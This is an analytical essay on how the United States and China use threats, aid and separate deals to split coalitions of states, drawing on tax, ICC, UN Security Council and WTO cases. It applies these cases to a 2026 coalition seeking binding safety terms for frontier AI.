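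Canada had no coalition behind it. The tax was a national law, only Canada's exporters risked being hurt over it, and the United States buys about three-quarters of what they sell abroad. Dependence on the American market doesn't always decide the outcome, though, since Britain had kept its own 2 per cent digital tax in the trade deal it reached with Washington the previous month.

The concession also brought no lasting relief. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent on 1 August 2025 and broke off talks again that October over a television advertisement. A threat has to come with a promise that the penalty will not follow if the target complies. Governments that watched Canada have reason to doubt that promise, and so less reason to give way.

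In the same week, the United States won a concession from a group of countries. About 140 countries and territories had agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies. If a company paid less in some country, its home government would collect the difference, and if it declined to, other countries could. This second rule protected the agreement against a large state that refused to take part.

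Republicans in Congress responded by drafting a clause, Section 899, that would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the US government judged unfair. On 28 June 2025 the other G7 members accepted an arrangement that exempts American-owned groups from both kinds of top-up, and Congress dropped the clause. The wider group of countries endorsed the exemption in January 2026. A government can still impose a minimum tax on the profits that American companies make within its borders.

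Members of the tax agreement gave up the provision that let them act without the United States, but they could keep the rest, and no country had to leave. A coalition for AI safety terms might depend on a similar provision, such as a ban on selling untested models in members' markets, wherever the developer is based. The tax case suggests that such a ban would draw threats of economic penalties.

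### When governments believe a threat

A government threatened with a penalty does better to give way when *p* × *c* is greater than *v*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of punishment, *c* is the damage and *v* is the value of keeping its position. If the position is worth 10 and the damage would be 40, the government should hold at a 20 per cent chance of punishment, when the expected loss is 8, and give way at 30 per cent, when it is 12. A very large penalty can therefore make a government give way even if it thinks the penalty is unlikely.

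The harm a penalty does to its sender affects *p* most directly. Tariffs on a major trading partner raise prices at home and invite retaliation, while barring a few Jamaican officials does the United States almost no harm. The shipping threats would have been expensive to carry out against all 63 of April's supporters, including most of Europe, but not against one small state at a time, which fits the way the Americans reportedly delivered them.

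Legal authority matters because a court or legislature can stop a penalty the executive has announced. Speed matters when the target must decide by a fixed date. Canada faced a tariff within days, and the IMO's delegates faced penalties that officials could begin to impose soon after the vote. If a penalty requires a year of investigation, the target government has time to find other markets or wait for an election in the country threatening it.

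Whether a target gives in also depends on the threatening state's record. In *Sending a Message* (2013), a study of American sanctions threats, Timothy Peterson found that targets were more likely to give in when Washington had recently punished another state that resisted, and less likely when it had recently backed down. Delegates in London had a recent example of punishment, since the United States began charging port fees on Chinese ships on 14 October 2025, the day their meeting opened. Less than a month later, it suspended those fees as part of a truce with Beijing, which was closer to backing down.

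Studies that look only at imposed sanctions find a low success rate, partly because they leave out states that comply when threatened. Suppose a power threatens 100 states and 60 comply at once. It punishes 25 of the 40 that refuse, and five of those 25 later comply. A researcher who counts only imposed penalties would find five successes in 25 cases, or 20 per cent, although 65 of the 100 threats succeeded.

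The political scientist Daniel Drezner tested this idea in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He found that a significant number of disputes ended before any sanction took effect, and that targets conceded more in those disputes than in ones where sanctions did take effect. The shipping vote would belong to the first group. A list of imposed sanctions would omit it, because the framework did not pass and the condition for retaliation never arose.

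The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, covers more than 1,400 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that never led to a penalty. This corrects part of the bias in earlier data, but the dataset can't include successful threats that officials made privately. Governments also choose whom to threaten, and presumably favour targets they expect to yield. A high success rate among past threats would therefore not carry over to a state picked at random, or to a group that a dominant power had so far thought too stubborn to threaten.

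Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), argues that a state expecting future conflict with the sender resists harder, because any concession today strengthens an adversary. An ally has less to fear from conceding and tends to concede more. Most signatories of the September 2026 call on frontier AI have friendly relations with Washington, so Drezner's argument implies that they would tend to concede more under American pressure.

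### What the tariff ruling removed

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used the 1977 law to threaten and impose tariffs on almost any country, at any rate, almost overnight and without a finding about the target's trade practices. The president's remaining tariff powers are slower to use or narrower in scope.

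| Power | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs of up to 15 per cent | 150 days unless Congress extends them, and in general the same for all countries |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Tariffs on goods whose import threatens national security | An investigation of each type of product |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs, fees or other restrictions against unfair trade practices | An investigation of the country's practices |
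| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Tariffs of up to 50 per cent on countries that discriminate against American trade | Untested, and open to legal challenge |
| Emergency Economic Powers Act | Frozen assets and blocked transactions | No tariffs |
| Export-control and immigration law | Limits on technology exports and on visas | Few that a foreign government could enforce |

Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 on the day of the ruling, covering imports from nearly every country. A uniform tariff is of little use for splitting a coalition, since a member that leaves faces the same tariff as one that stays. Section 301 is better suited to this because it can target a single country, and a foreign digital tax or regulation can be grounds for an investigation.

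The ruling would have changed little in London. It affects only the tariffs that could be imposed quickly, and leaves in place the other penalties the United States announced against supporters of the shipping framework: visa limits, sanctions on officials and port fees. Some states returned to the framework two months after the ruling, but by then they had had time to negotiate and faced no binding vote, so the timing is weak evidence of the ruling's effect.

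### Chinese pressure on Lithuania

China more often punishes states without announcing a penalty in advance or admitting to one afterwards. In November 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". Within weeks, Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would not clear their goods, but Beijing denied imposing an embargo.

Lithuania sold only about 1 per cent of its exports to China and could absorb the loss. China then pressed companies elsewhere in Europe to stop using Lithuanian parts, which spread the cost to states that were not part of the dispute. The EU took the case to the World Trade Organization and later adopted an instrument against economic coercion. When the EU suspended the case in January 2024, Lithuania still had not renamed the office.

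China can ease deniable penalties without admitting that it has backed down. But such penalties are weaker threats, because other governments have to work out what the offence was and what would end the punishment. There is no public evidence that China has penalised or threatened a state for seeking AI safety terms.

### From digital rules to frontier AI

The United States has already threatened economic penalties over laws in areas close to AI safety. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes or rules on digital services or markets that he would impose additional tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to them unless they removed measures he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral AI, the French developer that later signed the Paris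 Call, among the possible targets.

The complaint in both cases was that foreign governments were taxing or regulating American technology companies unfairly. A rule requiring independent testing before release would also fall mainly on American developers and could attract the same complaint. But neither threat mentioned testing, incident reports or verification. The draft State Department letter on Pax Silica comes closer. If sent, it would make states choose between that initiative and conflicting ones, but it concerns membership and does not mention safety terms.

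Unlike in any of these cases, the US government actually cut off access in June 2026, when its directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Both allies and rivals lost access, whatever they had said about AI safety. The directive came three months before the Finnish and Norwegian call, so it cannot have been a punishment for signing the call. It also came with no known demand that a foreign government could have met to regain access, so it was not a threat in the sense used here.

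The withdrawal makes a later threat easier to believe. Washington has shown that it has the legal means to withdraw a frontier model from foreign users and can do so quickly, and the tariff ruling does not affect export controls. American customers lost the models as well. A cut-off aimed at one country could spare them if the company could restrict access by customer or location, but the company would still lose revenue, and that country's government would have a reason to look for another supplier.

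Twenty countries signed the September call after watching this happen, so fear of losing access did not keep them from making a weak commitment. There is no public record of the United States or China tying a trade penalty or a loss of AI access to a state's position on AI safety. Washington made its shipping threats in the last months before a binding vote, and the states asking for AI safety terms have not yet put anything binding to a vote.

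## Inducements: aid, access and separate agreements

A dominant power can also try to make a separate deal with each state by offering money, technology or protection in exchange. The United States made the best-documented attempt after 2002, when it asked governments individually to promise never to hand over an American to the International Criminal Court (ICC). About 100 agreed, but the court kept gaining members.

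### The campaign over the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), took effect in July 2002. The ICC tries individuals for war crimes and other grave abuses, and it can try suspects of any nationality if the crime took place in a member state. The United States never joined. Its officials feared that the court would prosecute American soldiers for legitimate uses of force, or civilians for carrying out US foreign policy.

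Article 98 of the treaty bars the court from asking a state to surrender a suspect if that would make the state break certain agreements with another country. Washington therefore proposed "Article 98 agreements", in which two governments promise not to surrender each other's citizens to the court unless both consent. Supporters likened them to the routine agreements that keep American troops abroad out of local courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America*, a 2007 briefing for Congress. Many critics replied that Article 98 covers only soldiers and officials whom a government has sent abroad, not all of its citizens there.

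Congress used aid to press members of the International Criminal Court to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. Starting in July 2003, the American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002 banned military aid to members that had not signed. NATO members and other designated allies, such as Japan and Argentina, were exempt, and the president could waive the ban for others. For the 2005 budget year, the Nethercutt Amendment extended the penalty to Economic Support Funds, a form of aid for strategically important countries.

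Strictly speaking, cutting aid that a state already receives is a threat. But foreign aid needs a new decision every year, so an offer to continue it is hard to distinguish from an inducement. The government deciding whether to sign stands to lose the same amount whether the aid is treated as a threat or an inducement.

Angola became the 100th country to sign in May 2005, and the State Department publicly announced no more after that. The total overstates how many court members gave way, because Washington also sought signatures from non-members, which had made no commitment to the court and faced no ban on aid. Some of the agreements also never took effect. A senator opening a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2006 said that several governments had signed but could not get their legislatures to ratify.

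According to the Congressional Research Service, Latin America and the Caribbean had 22 court members in March 2007. Argentina was exempt from the aid cuts. Of the other 21, nine had an agreement in force and 12 faced cuts, including Bolivia, which had signed an agreement but not ratified it. More than half of the members exposed to the penalty had therefore held out. American newspapers counted 35 countries worldwide that lost military aid when the ban began in July 2003, though some reports put the number near 50.

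The sums were small. In the year before the ban, the 12 countries shared about $4.65 million in military training, which paid for 771 officers and officials to study in the United States. The ban on grants for military equipment cost them $4.4 million in 2005 and $3 million in 2006. Economic aid was larger, at least $42.6 million in 2004. Mexico, which received $11.4 million of that, ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005 knowing that it might lose the money, and a government spokesman said it would support the court "whatever the cost". The loss would have been small for an economy the size of Mexico's, so its decision is weak evidence of how states respond to heavier pressure.

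The policy also hurt the United States. Far fewer Latin American officers came for training, and an expert witness warned senators that Latin American countries might turn to China, Russia or Venezuela instead. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said that penalising key military partners could be "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot". In October 2006 President George W. Bush waived the ban on training for 21 countries, and Congress then abolished the training ban. In November he waived the restriction on economic aid for 14 countries, including Mexico, Kenya and South Africa. Congress repealed the rest of the ban on military aid in 2008 and let the restriction on economic aid lapse the following year.

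Governments that had held out for three years thus got their aid back without signing. Those that had signed could see their neighbours receiving the same aid without an agreement, and so had a reason to hold out longer next time. Kenya refused an Article 98 agreement in the 2000s, voted to delay the shipping charge in 2025 and signed the call for control of frontier AI in 2026, so a state's record on one issue is a poor guide to its response on another.

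### Why some members refused

In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) used the campaign to examine whether treaties restrain governments. This is usually hard to show because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, so compliance may reflect who joined rather than what the treaty did. The United States challenged ICC members' commitment after they had joined, and it made the same request of non-members. Kelley asked why some states signed and others did not, and examined the reasons governments gave for refusing.

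American power and the threat of military sanctions explained some of the signatures. But many of the governments that refused emphasised the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment. Kelley concluded that treaties constrain states as well as attracting those already willing to comply, and that some state preferences are partly moral.

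A government can cite morality whatever its real motive. The campaign was particularly unpopular in South America, where most citizens supported accountability for past abuses, so a president might have refused mainly to please voters. But many of the refusing governments gave up aid, which makes their moral explanations more credible than if they had lost nothing by refusing.

Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of influence in international politics*, used the same episode to study sanctions. Because Washington had asked every country, they could see who signed, how quickly, and whether the penalty followed, not just in the cases that became public disputes. A state's power relative to the United States and its dependence on the United States helped explain its decision. Alliances and security ties mattered less than earlier research had suggested.

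That result fits poorly with Drezner's argument that allies concede more readily than adversaries. The American law may explain part of the difference, because it exempted many of Washington's closest allies from the penalty, which gave them less reason to sign.

The rule-of-law finding gives little reason to expect a coalition on AI safety terms to hold. ICC members had ratified a treaty before anyone asked them to make an exception, but the signatories of the September 2026 call have made no legal commitment. A signatory could therefore accept a separate deal without breaking one, and its courts and lawyers would have no grounds to object.

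The EU tried to counter the American offer by opposing the agreements and cautioning countries that hoped to join the EU against signing, according to testimony at the Senate hearing. For those countries, EU membership was probably worth far more than American military aid. A coalition can therefore benefit from having a large member with something valuable to offer.

### What the agreements did to the court

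An Article 98 agreement stops one government from surrendering Americans to the International Criminal Court, but the court can still investigate them and another member can still surrender them. Court members that signed kept all their other duties, including the duty to arrest suspects of other nationalities.

The court grew and began its work during the campaign. It had 104 members by March 2007 and 125 by January 2025. It opened investigations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Sudan's Darfur region. In March 2005 the United States let the UN Security Council refer Darfur to the court. Later that year the court issued its first arrest warrants, for five people implicated in the conflict in northern Uganda.

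The United States still gained from each agreement in force, because it removed one more country from which an American might be sent to The Hague. It did not need a critical number of signatures, so it had no use for the payments in theoretical models that are made only if a member's exit is decisive. The treaty had also passed its threshold of 60 ratifications, so no single agreement could have undone the court.

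An equivalent exemption from AI testing would be much more damaging. The ICC can do most of its work without trying an American. But if members of an AI testing treaty each agreed separately not to apply it to American developers, they would exclude many of the models the treaty was meant to cover. The coalition would have failed through dilution of its terms, even if every member stayed and inspectors kept inspecting other companies' models.

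The agreements did not end Washington's dispute with the court either. Just Security (2025) reported that in 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on several judges and the chief prosecutor in retaliation for investigations of American and Israeli officials. Those sanctions put pressure on the court's staff without requiring any state to change its position.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

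The UN Security Council offers a better test of positive inducements. Ten of its 15 seats rotate among states elected for two-year terms, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If the United States pays for votes, its aid to a country should rise when the country joins the Council and fall when it leaves.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for this pattern in American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They adjusted for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends, and compared each country with itself in other years to remove the effect of permanent differences between countries. Large regional powers, for example, win seats more often and may also attract more aid.

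American aid rose by an average of 59 per cent while a country held a seat. Average aid in the sample was about $26 million a year in 1996 dollars, so the increase was worth roughly $16 million. The estimate is statistically weak. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in up to one study in ten.

The increase in aid also varied widely between years. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Council. Members received no significant increase in years with little coverage and nearly 170 per cent more aid in the third of years with the most. A country campaigns for its seat years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during its term, so this variation comes close to a natural experiment.

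The timing supports the same explanation. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to its seat, but not in the year before. It peaked in the second year of the term and then fell almost to its earlier level. If a seat had merely drawn donors' attention to the country's poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

Kuziemko and Werker examined which countries held a seat but not how they voted. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) added voting records, covering 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Using data on American aid paid out since 1960, they found that a seat by itself was associated with about 18 per cent more aid, a result also significant only at the 10 per cent level. The pattern matches Kuziemko and Werker's, but the average effect is much smaller.

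The result became clearer once they separated members by their votes:

| Type of funding | Members that always voted with the United States that year | Members that differed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| American aid | 42 per cent more | No significant change |
| International Monetary Fund loans | 51 per cent more | No significant change |
| World Bank loans | 51 per cent more | No significant change |

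The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for American aid and the IMF, but not for the World Bank. To check whether the loyal voters were simply friendlier governments, Dreher and colleagues controlled for each country's voting record in the UN General Assembly. The increase in American aid then fell to about 33 per cent.

It is less certain that the money changed anyone's vote. The Council adopts many resolutions unanimously, and in about half the cases a member went the whole year without voting against the United States. Some of the aid may therefore have gone to governments that would have voted yes without it. Annual figures also can't show whether a payment came before or after a particular vote. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that a factor they did not measure could have affected both voting and aid.

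Research on the UN Security Council has found that the United States tends to reward friends directly and less friendly states through international lenders, where voters are less likely to notice. Tanzania's American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Ecuador's American aid was cut during its term in 1991 and 1992, but its World Bank funding had jumped from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990 and stayed high the next year. Researchers looking for inducements in AI diplomacy could miss them if they examined only agreements between governments and ignored development banks and companies.

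A Council vote is also unusually easy to reward, because it is public and happens on a known date. A donor that wanted a government to soften its demands on AI testing would have more trouble telling whether the government had done so.

### What suppliers of AI can offer

The United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN scientific panel figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Both can therefore offer other states things they cannot easily get elsewhere.

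The organisers of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An offer of technology in return for concessions on safety may therefore appeal to governments, because they would be trading their second priority for their first.

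How much power the supplier keeps depends on what it can later take back.

| Benefit | Example | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors | Future deliveries and support, though installed chips keep working |
| Hosted frontier models | The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated access to Mythos 5 | All access, at once |
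| Cloud capacity | Rented computing in a foreign company's data centres | All access, subject to the contract |
| Investment | American grants for supply-chain projects | Later instalments |
| Security cooperation | Military protection and shared intelligence | Future help |
| Open-weight models | Chinese models that users run on their own machines | Later versions only |

A hosted model gives its supplier the most control, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

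### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and other AI inputs. Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24. The other 14, all listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, are the United States, Australia, Britain, Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

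Members get closer cooperation with Washington and some practical benefits. The State Department plans three funding agreements of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that would verify shipments of AI equipment and speed them through customs. The system would start at Panama's ports and, if that went well, extend to other members. These sums are small compared with the cost of a single large data centre, and most members probably value the relationship more than the grants.

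The June summit also produced a statement on "AI opportunity" from the United States and 34 other countries. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A compulsory test before release is a restriction, so a state that shared this view might hesitate to demand one. But Helberg did not ask anyone to renounce testing, and no known term of Pax Silica requires it.

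France initially opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. Brookings cites this as an example of European fragmentation but does not report why France dropped its opposition. France did not join as an individual member. The EU's membership did not stop Ursula von der Leyen from signing the call for control of frontier AI on behalf of the Commission three months later.

Norway and Finland provide even stronger evidence, because both already belonged to Pax Silica in June and still launched the call in September. Belonging to an American supply initiative evidently did not prevent them from asking for mandatory testing and an international institution. The draft State Department letter could have changed this if Washington had sent it and treated the proposed institution as a conflicting initiative, because membership in Pax Silica would then have depended on staying out of the institution.

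### American export deals

The United States has increasingly dealt with other countries individually over AI technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with 18 close partners in the top tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and turned to separate agreements.

The United States' arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, announced the same month, included a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to protect American technology from diversion to other countries. These conditions concern money and security rather than AI safety. The Emirates later signed the September 2026 call.

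In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Support can include government loans and guarantees. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from American adversaries. The order does not make support depend on the buyer's views about safety rules. But a country that buys the whole package from one group of suppliers will find it expensive to switch, so the programme can create dependence without any political condition.

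Britain's experience shows that the United States attaches conditions to technology cooperation. The two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States suspended the deal that December, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with Britain's position on digital regulation, food standards and other trade matters. A future British law on AI testing could plausibly draw a similar complaint, but there is no report that the prospect of one did so in 2025.

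Shah (2026), in *G7 Proposes AI Trusted Partner Tier*, claims that France, Germany, Japan and Britain proposed a common tier of access to American models at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, and that the American delegation rejected it and insisted on country-by-country licences. If this is true, it is important because a common tier would have prevented Washington from favouring one ally over another.

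The claim remains unconfirmed. Shah is a business consultant writing on his own site, and he names no diplomat or document, crediting only the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in general terms. In their summary of the summit, Tanner and colleagues cover the leaders' nine declarations and their discussions of supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, but mention no such proposal. Shah also says the update of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 reporting scheme for developers, coincided with the summit, whereas Tanner and colleagues date it to May. The claim fits Washington's general preference for bilateral deals, which may make it seem better supported than it is.

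### China's offers

China's most widely available offer is its open-weight models. Brookings describes the best of them as close to the frontier and very cheap to obtain. Their quality and low price make it harder for a middle power to justify paying for its own general-purpose model.

An open model is a weak instrument of pressure because Beijing can't switch off a copy that a ministry in Nairobi runs on its own computers, and can't easily give the model to one country while denying it to another. Beijing can still influence users through later versions, technical support and the equipment they buy to run the model. Its position in robotics gives it more leverage, since China accounted for 54 per cent of new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

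China also offers training and membership in a new international organisation. In a 2024 plan for AI capacity-building, it promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, its planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance. At the same conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. None of the reported terms requires members to oppose testing or verification by others.

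One Chinese initiative overlaps with the coalition's aims. A state-backed research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. A developing country could gain useful testing expertise from this and might then see less need for the international institution that Norway and Finland want, although nobody has asked it to choose between the two.

### Conditions and dependence

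No public record shows the United States or China offering a benefit in return for a weaker position on AI safety. The United States has attached conditions to its offers about investment, trade and the security of its technology. China's offers have fewer visible conditions, but its handling of Lithuania suggests that it may not announce the ones it has.

Dependence is much better documented. It can influence a government even when nobody states a condition, because ministers may avoid a position they think would put supplies at risk. If this were already happening widely, members of Pax Silica would probably have been reluctant to sign the September call.

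Pax Silica members were more likely to sign it than other states. Leaving out the United States and the EU, eight of Pax Silica's 22 member countries (36 per cent) signed: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Among the other 170 UN members, 12 (7 per cent) signed. Richer countries with an interest in AI are more likely to join both, so the comparison does not mean that Pax Silica encouraged its members to sign. The other 14 members, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, did not sign, and some may have stayed out to avoid annoying Washington. But the figures count against the idea that membership generally keeps governments quiet about safety.

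Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's new organisation, and it also signed the September call. It could do all three partly because the call requires so little.

A binding treaty would be a harder test, and the timing is less favourable than it was for the ICC. Members of the court had already ratified the Rome Statute when Washington asked for exemptions, and most stood to lose fairly little aid. The states seeking AI safety terms are arranging their supply of AI systems first. By the time they have a treaty to ratify, their hospitals, banks and armed forces may rely on systems from the United States or China, and either country could then ask for an exemption with far more to withhold than Mexico's $11.4 million.

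## What kept trade coalitions together or broke them

Scholars have studied coalitions of weaker states most closely at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members decide by consensus, so any government can in principle block a deal, but a poor country that blocks one alone can expect to suffer for it. Two groups of developing countries tried to share that risk. The Like Minded Group fell apart at a conference in Doha in November 2001. The G20 of developing countries, which is unrelated to the G20 of large economies, held together at Cancún in September 2003 but lost several members soon afterwards.

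### The Like Minded Group at Doha

Patel (2007) dates the Like Minded Group to 1996. It had about 14 members by the time of Doha. Third World Network, a research and campaign organisation, lists 15 countries behind a later joint proposal: six in Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe), five in Asia (India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka), and Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Jamaica. The group opposed a new round of trade talks until it got dozens of changes to how the previous round's agreements worked in practice. It particularly opposed talks on the "Singapore issues" (investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures).

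*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Amrita Narlikar and Odell, 2006) is named for the group's all-or-nothing approach. From 1998 the group made detailed proposals that would have shifted value from rich countries to poor ones, and it refused the rich countries any gain until they granted its demands. Narlikar and Odell conclude that, despite a great deal of professional work in Geneva, the group came away from Doha with a major loss and fairly small gains. The loss was presumably the new round itself, which ministers launched with most of the old grievances unresolved.

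The United States and the EU could concede less by satisfying each member's favourite demand than by meeting all the demands. Panagariya (2002), in *India at Doha*, an economist's account written two months after the conference, reports that Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya had all opposed the Singapore issues as clearly as India did, but accepted a compromise once they were promised their own preferred concessions. The American trade representative, Robert Zoellick, gave special concessions to virtually every member he could, because the United States had made a new round its highest priority after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

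One of these deals concerned the EU's trade preferences for former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The preferences broke the WTO's rule of equal treatment, so they needed a waiver. The WTO could have handled the waiver through its normal procedures, but Panagariya says it moved the decision to Doha to win those countries' support for the round. Seven of the 15 states on Third World Network's list benefited from the preferences.

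India was left as the last holdout. Its commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, signed only after the conference chairman stated that any member could prevent talks on the Singapore issues from starting in 2003. The *Financial Times* called India the "worst villain" of the meeting. Panagariya considers this unfair because India's dispute just happened to be the last one settled. The EU had delayed the conference by almost a day over farm export subsidies, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states had threatened to walk out over their waiver.

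Holding out also achieved something. The chairman's statement had doubtful legal standing, but poorer countries refused to open talks on the Singapore issues at Cancún, and the WTO dropped three of the four in 2004.

Developing countries had a clear success at the same conference in Doha. Brazil, India and South Africa led a campaign to stop the WTO's intellectual property agreement from obstructing access to medicines. The resulting declaration recognises each government's right to license production of a patented drug without the owner's consent. Narlikar and Odell point out that this coalition used a mixed strategy, which combines demands with some willingness to trade concessions.

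The comparison is useful because the two coalitions faced the same outsiders in the same week. India belonged to both, and Kenya and Zimbabwe, also Like Minded members, helped draft the declaration's final wording. The medicines coalition focused on a single subject and left room to bargain. It was also lucky that the American government, after the anthrax attacks of October 2001, had itself threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward to deny other governments the same power.

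### The G20 at Cancún

The next coalition formed in under three weeks. On 13 August 2003 the United States and the EU published a joint text on farm trade that would have left most of their subsidies in place. Farm exporters such as Brazil had hoped for American support against European subsidies, and countries that wanted to protect their own farmers had hoped for European support. The joint text disappointed both groups, so neither had a better partner than the other. Brazil and India drafted a counter-proposal, which had 20 signatories by 2 September. They were 14 Latin American countries, including Argentina and Mexico, along with China, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and South Africa.

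Sources disagree about which countries joined later. *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) lists Egypt and Kenya, while Global Policy Forum lists Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria.

Diplomats from rich countries expected the G20 to break up, with good reason. It combined exporters that wanted open markets with India, whose roughly 650 million small farmers wanted protection from imports. It included small states that were easy to pressure. It also demanded a lot and offered very little in return, as the Like Minded Group had.

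Narlikar and Tussie interviewed delegates before and during the conference to find out why the coalition survived. They give most weight to how the members handled their differences. The coalition demanded deep cuts in rich countries' subsidies and better access to their markets, which the exporters wanted. For India and other cautious members, it also sought exemptions for developing countries, including one from expanding the quotas of farm goods they admit at low tariffs. The members had therefore already dealt with the largest disagreement that an outsider could have tried to exploit.

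The G20 also avoided quarrelling with a separate alliance, which grew to 33 developing countries and wanted the right to shield certain crops from tariff cuts. The G20 included a version of that demand in its own proposal, and several states belonged to both groups.

Brazil, China and India mattered most to the smaller members, which would have had reason to leave first if those three had shown any sign of disagreement. A small state fears being the last one left, so one departure can set off others, which Narlikar and Tussie call a "dominoes effect". Delegates described considerable pressure at the conference. The United States reportedly offered some Central American countries larger import quotas and threatened to slow regional trade integration. There were also rumours of splits and telephone calls to governments at home.

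But no G20 member faced the hardest test, a choice between the group and a finished deal, because the conference collapsed over the Singapore issues on 14 September, before ministers reached a final bargain on farming. Narlikar and Tussie acknowledge this, and add that the United States and the European Union may have wanted an agreement less than they had at Doha. They still think the attempts to split the group were serious, and suggest that the US and EU underestimated it because they remembered how the Like Minded Group had ended.

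Cohesion did not win the G20 its demands at Cancún either, since it went home without an agreement.

### The six members that left

The pressure continued after the conference. Zoellick wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States would pursue free trade with "can-do" countries. Senator Charles Grassley, whose committee handled trade agreements, said he would take note of which countries had been constructive at Cancún when considering future partners. El Salvador was the first to leave the G20, and Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru followed that autumn.

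All six wanted a trade agreement with the United States. The table sorts the original 20 signatories by what they were seeking from Washington at the time.

| Trade relations with the United States, autumn 2003 | Members | Left the G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the Central American Free Trade Agreement | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala | All three |
| Seeking an Andean agreement | Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru | All except Bolivia |
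| Negotiating or preparing other agreements | South Africa, Thailand | None |
| Agreement already signed | Chile, Mexico | None |
| No bilateral agreement close | Argentina, Brazil, China, Cuba, India, Pakistan, Paraguay, the Philippines, Venezuela | None |

Six of the nine members seeking a trade agreement with the United States left, compared with none of the other 11. Public warnings came before most of the departures. This is about the strongest public evidence that bilateral pressure moved particular states, but it does not show that pressure alone was responsible, because governments seeking such an agreement may also have been less inclined toward confrontation from the start.

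Mexico stayed even though it sold close to 90 per cent of its exports to the United States and depended on the American market more than almost any other country. But a treaty had guaranteed its access to that market since 1994, while the Andean countries relied on temporary American preferences that were due to expire in 2006. A government therefore seems more vulnerable to an outside power that can still withhold something it needs than to one that it merely trades with a lot.

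South Africa and Thailand do not fit this explanation neatly, because both wanted agreements and neither left the coalition. President George W. Bush announced plans for talks with Thailand that October even though it was still a member. Perhaps Washington did not intend to punish every member, or cared more about Thailand as a partner. South Africa and Thailand also sent a much smaller share of their exports to the United States than the Central American countries did.

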